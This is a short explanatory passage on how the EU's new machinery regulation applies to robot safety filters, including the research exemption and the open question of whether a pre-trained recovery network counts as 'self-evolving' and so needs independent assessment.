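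Researchers have paid limited attention to such standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer dealt with standardisation.

The European Union's new machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, with no transitional period, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a guide from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. Manufacturers must use the old directive through 19 January.

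The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) counts software as a possible safety component. A company that sold a safety filter separately to protect people from a robot could therefore have to meet its requirements. The regulation exempts research machinery specially designed for temporary use in laboratories, so a robot built for the test could complete the whole protocol without complying. Some flying robots come under aviation law instead.

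Some products also need an assessment by an independent body. According to a European Parliament summary, these include safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The phrase clearly covers a filter that keeps learning while the robot works. It is less clear whether it covers PS2-RL, whose recovery network stops learning before deployment but still determines which states the filter allows. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, a post by the certification company Intertek, argues that even a model trained in advance may qualify if its behaviour adapts during operation. This interpretation is not an official ruling, so a manufacturer would need to settle the question before deciding which tests and documents to prepare.
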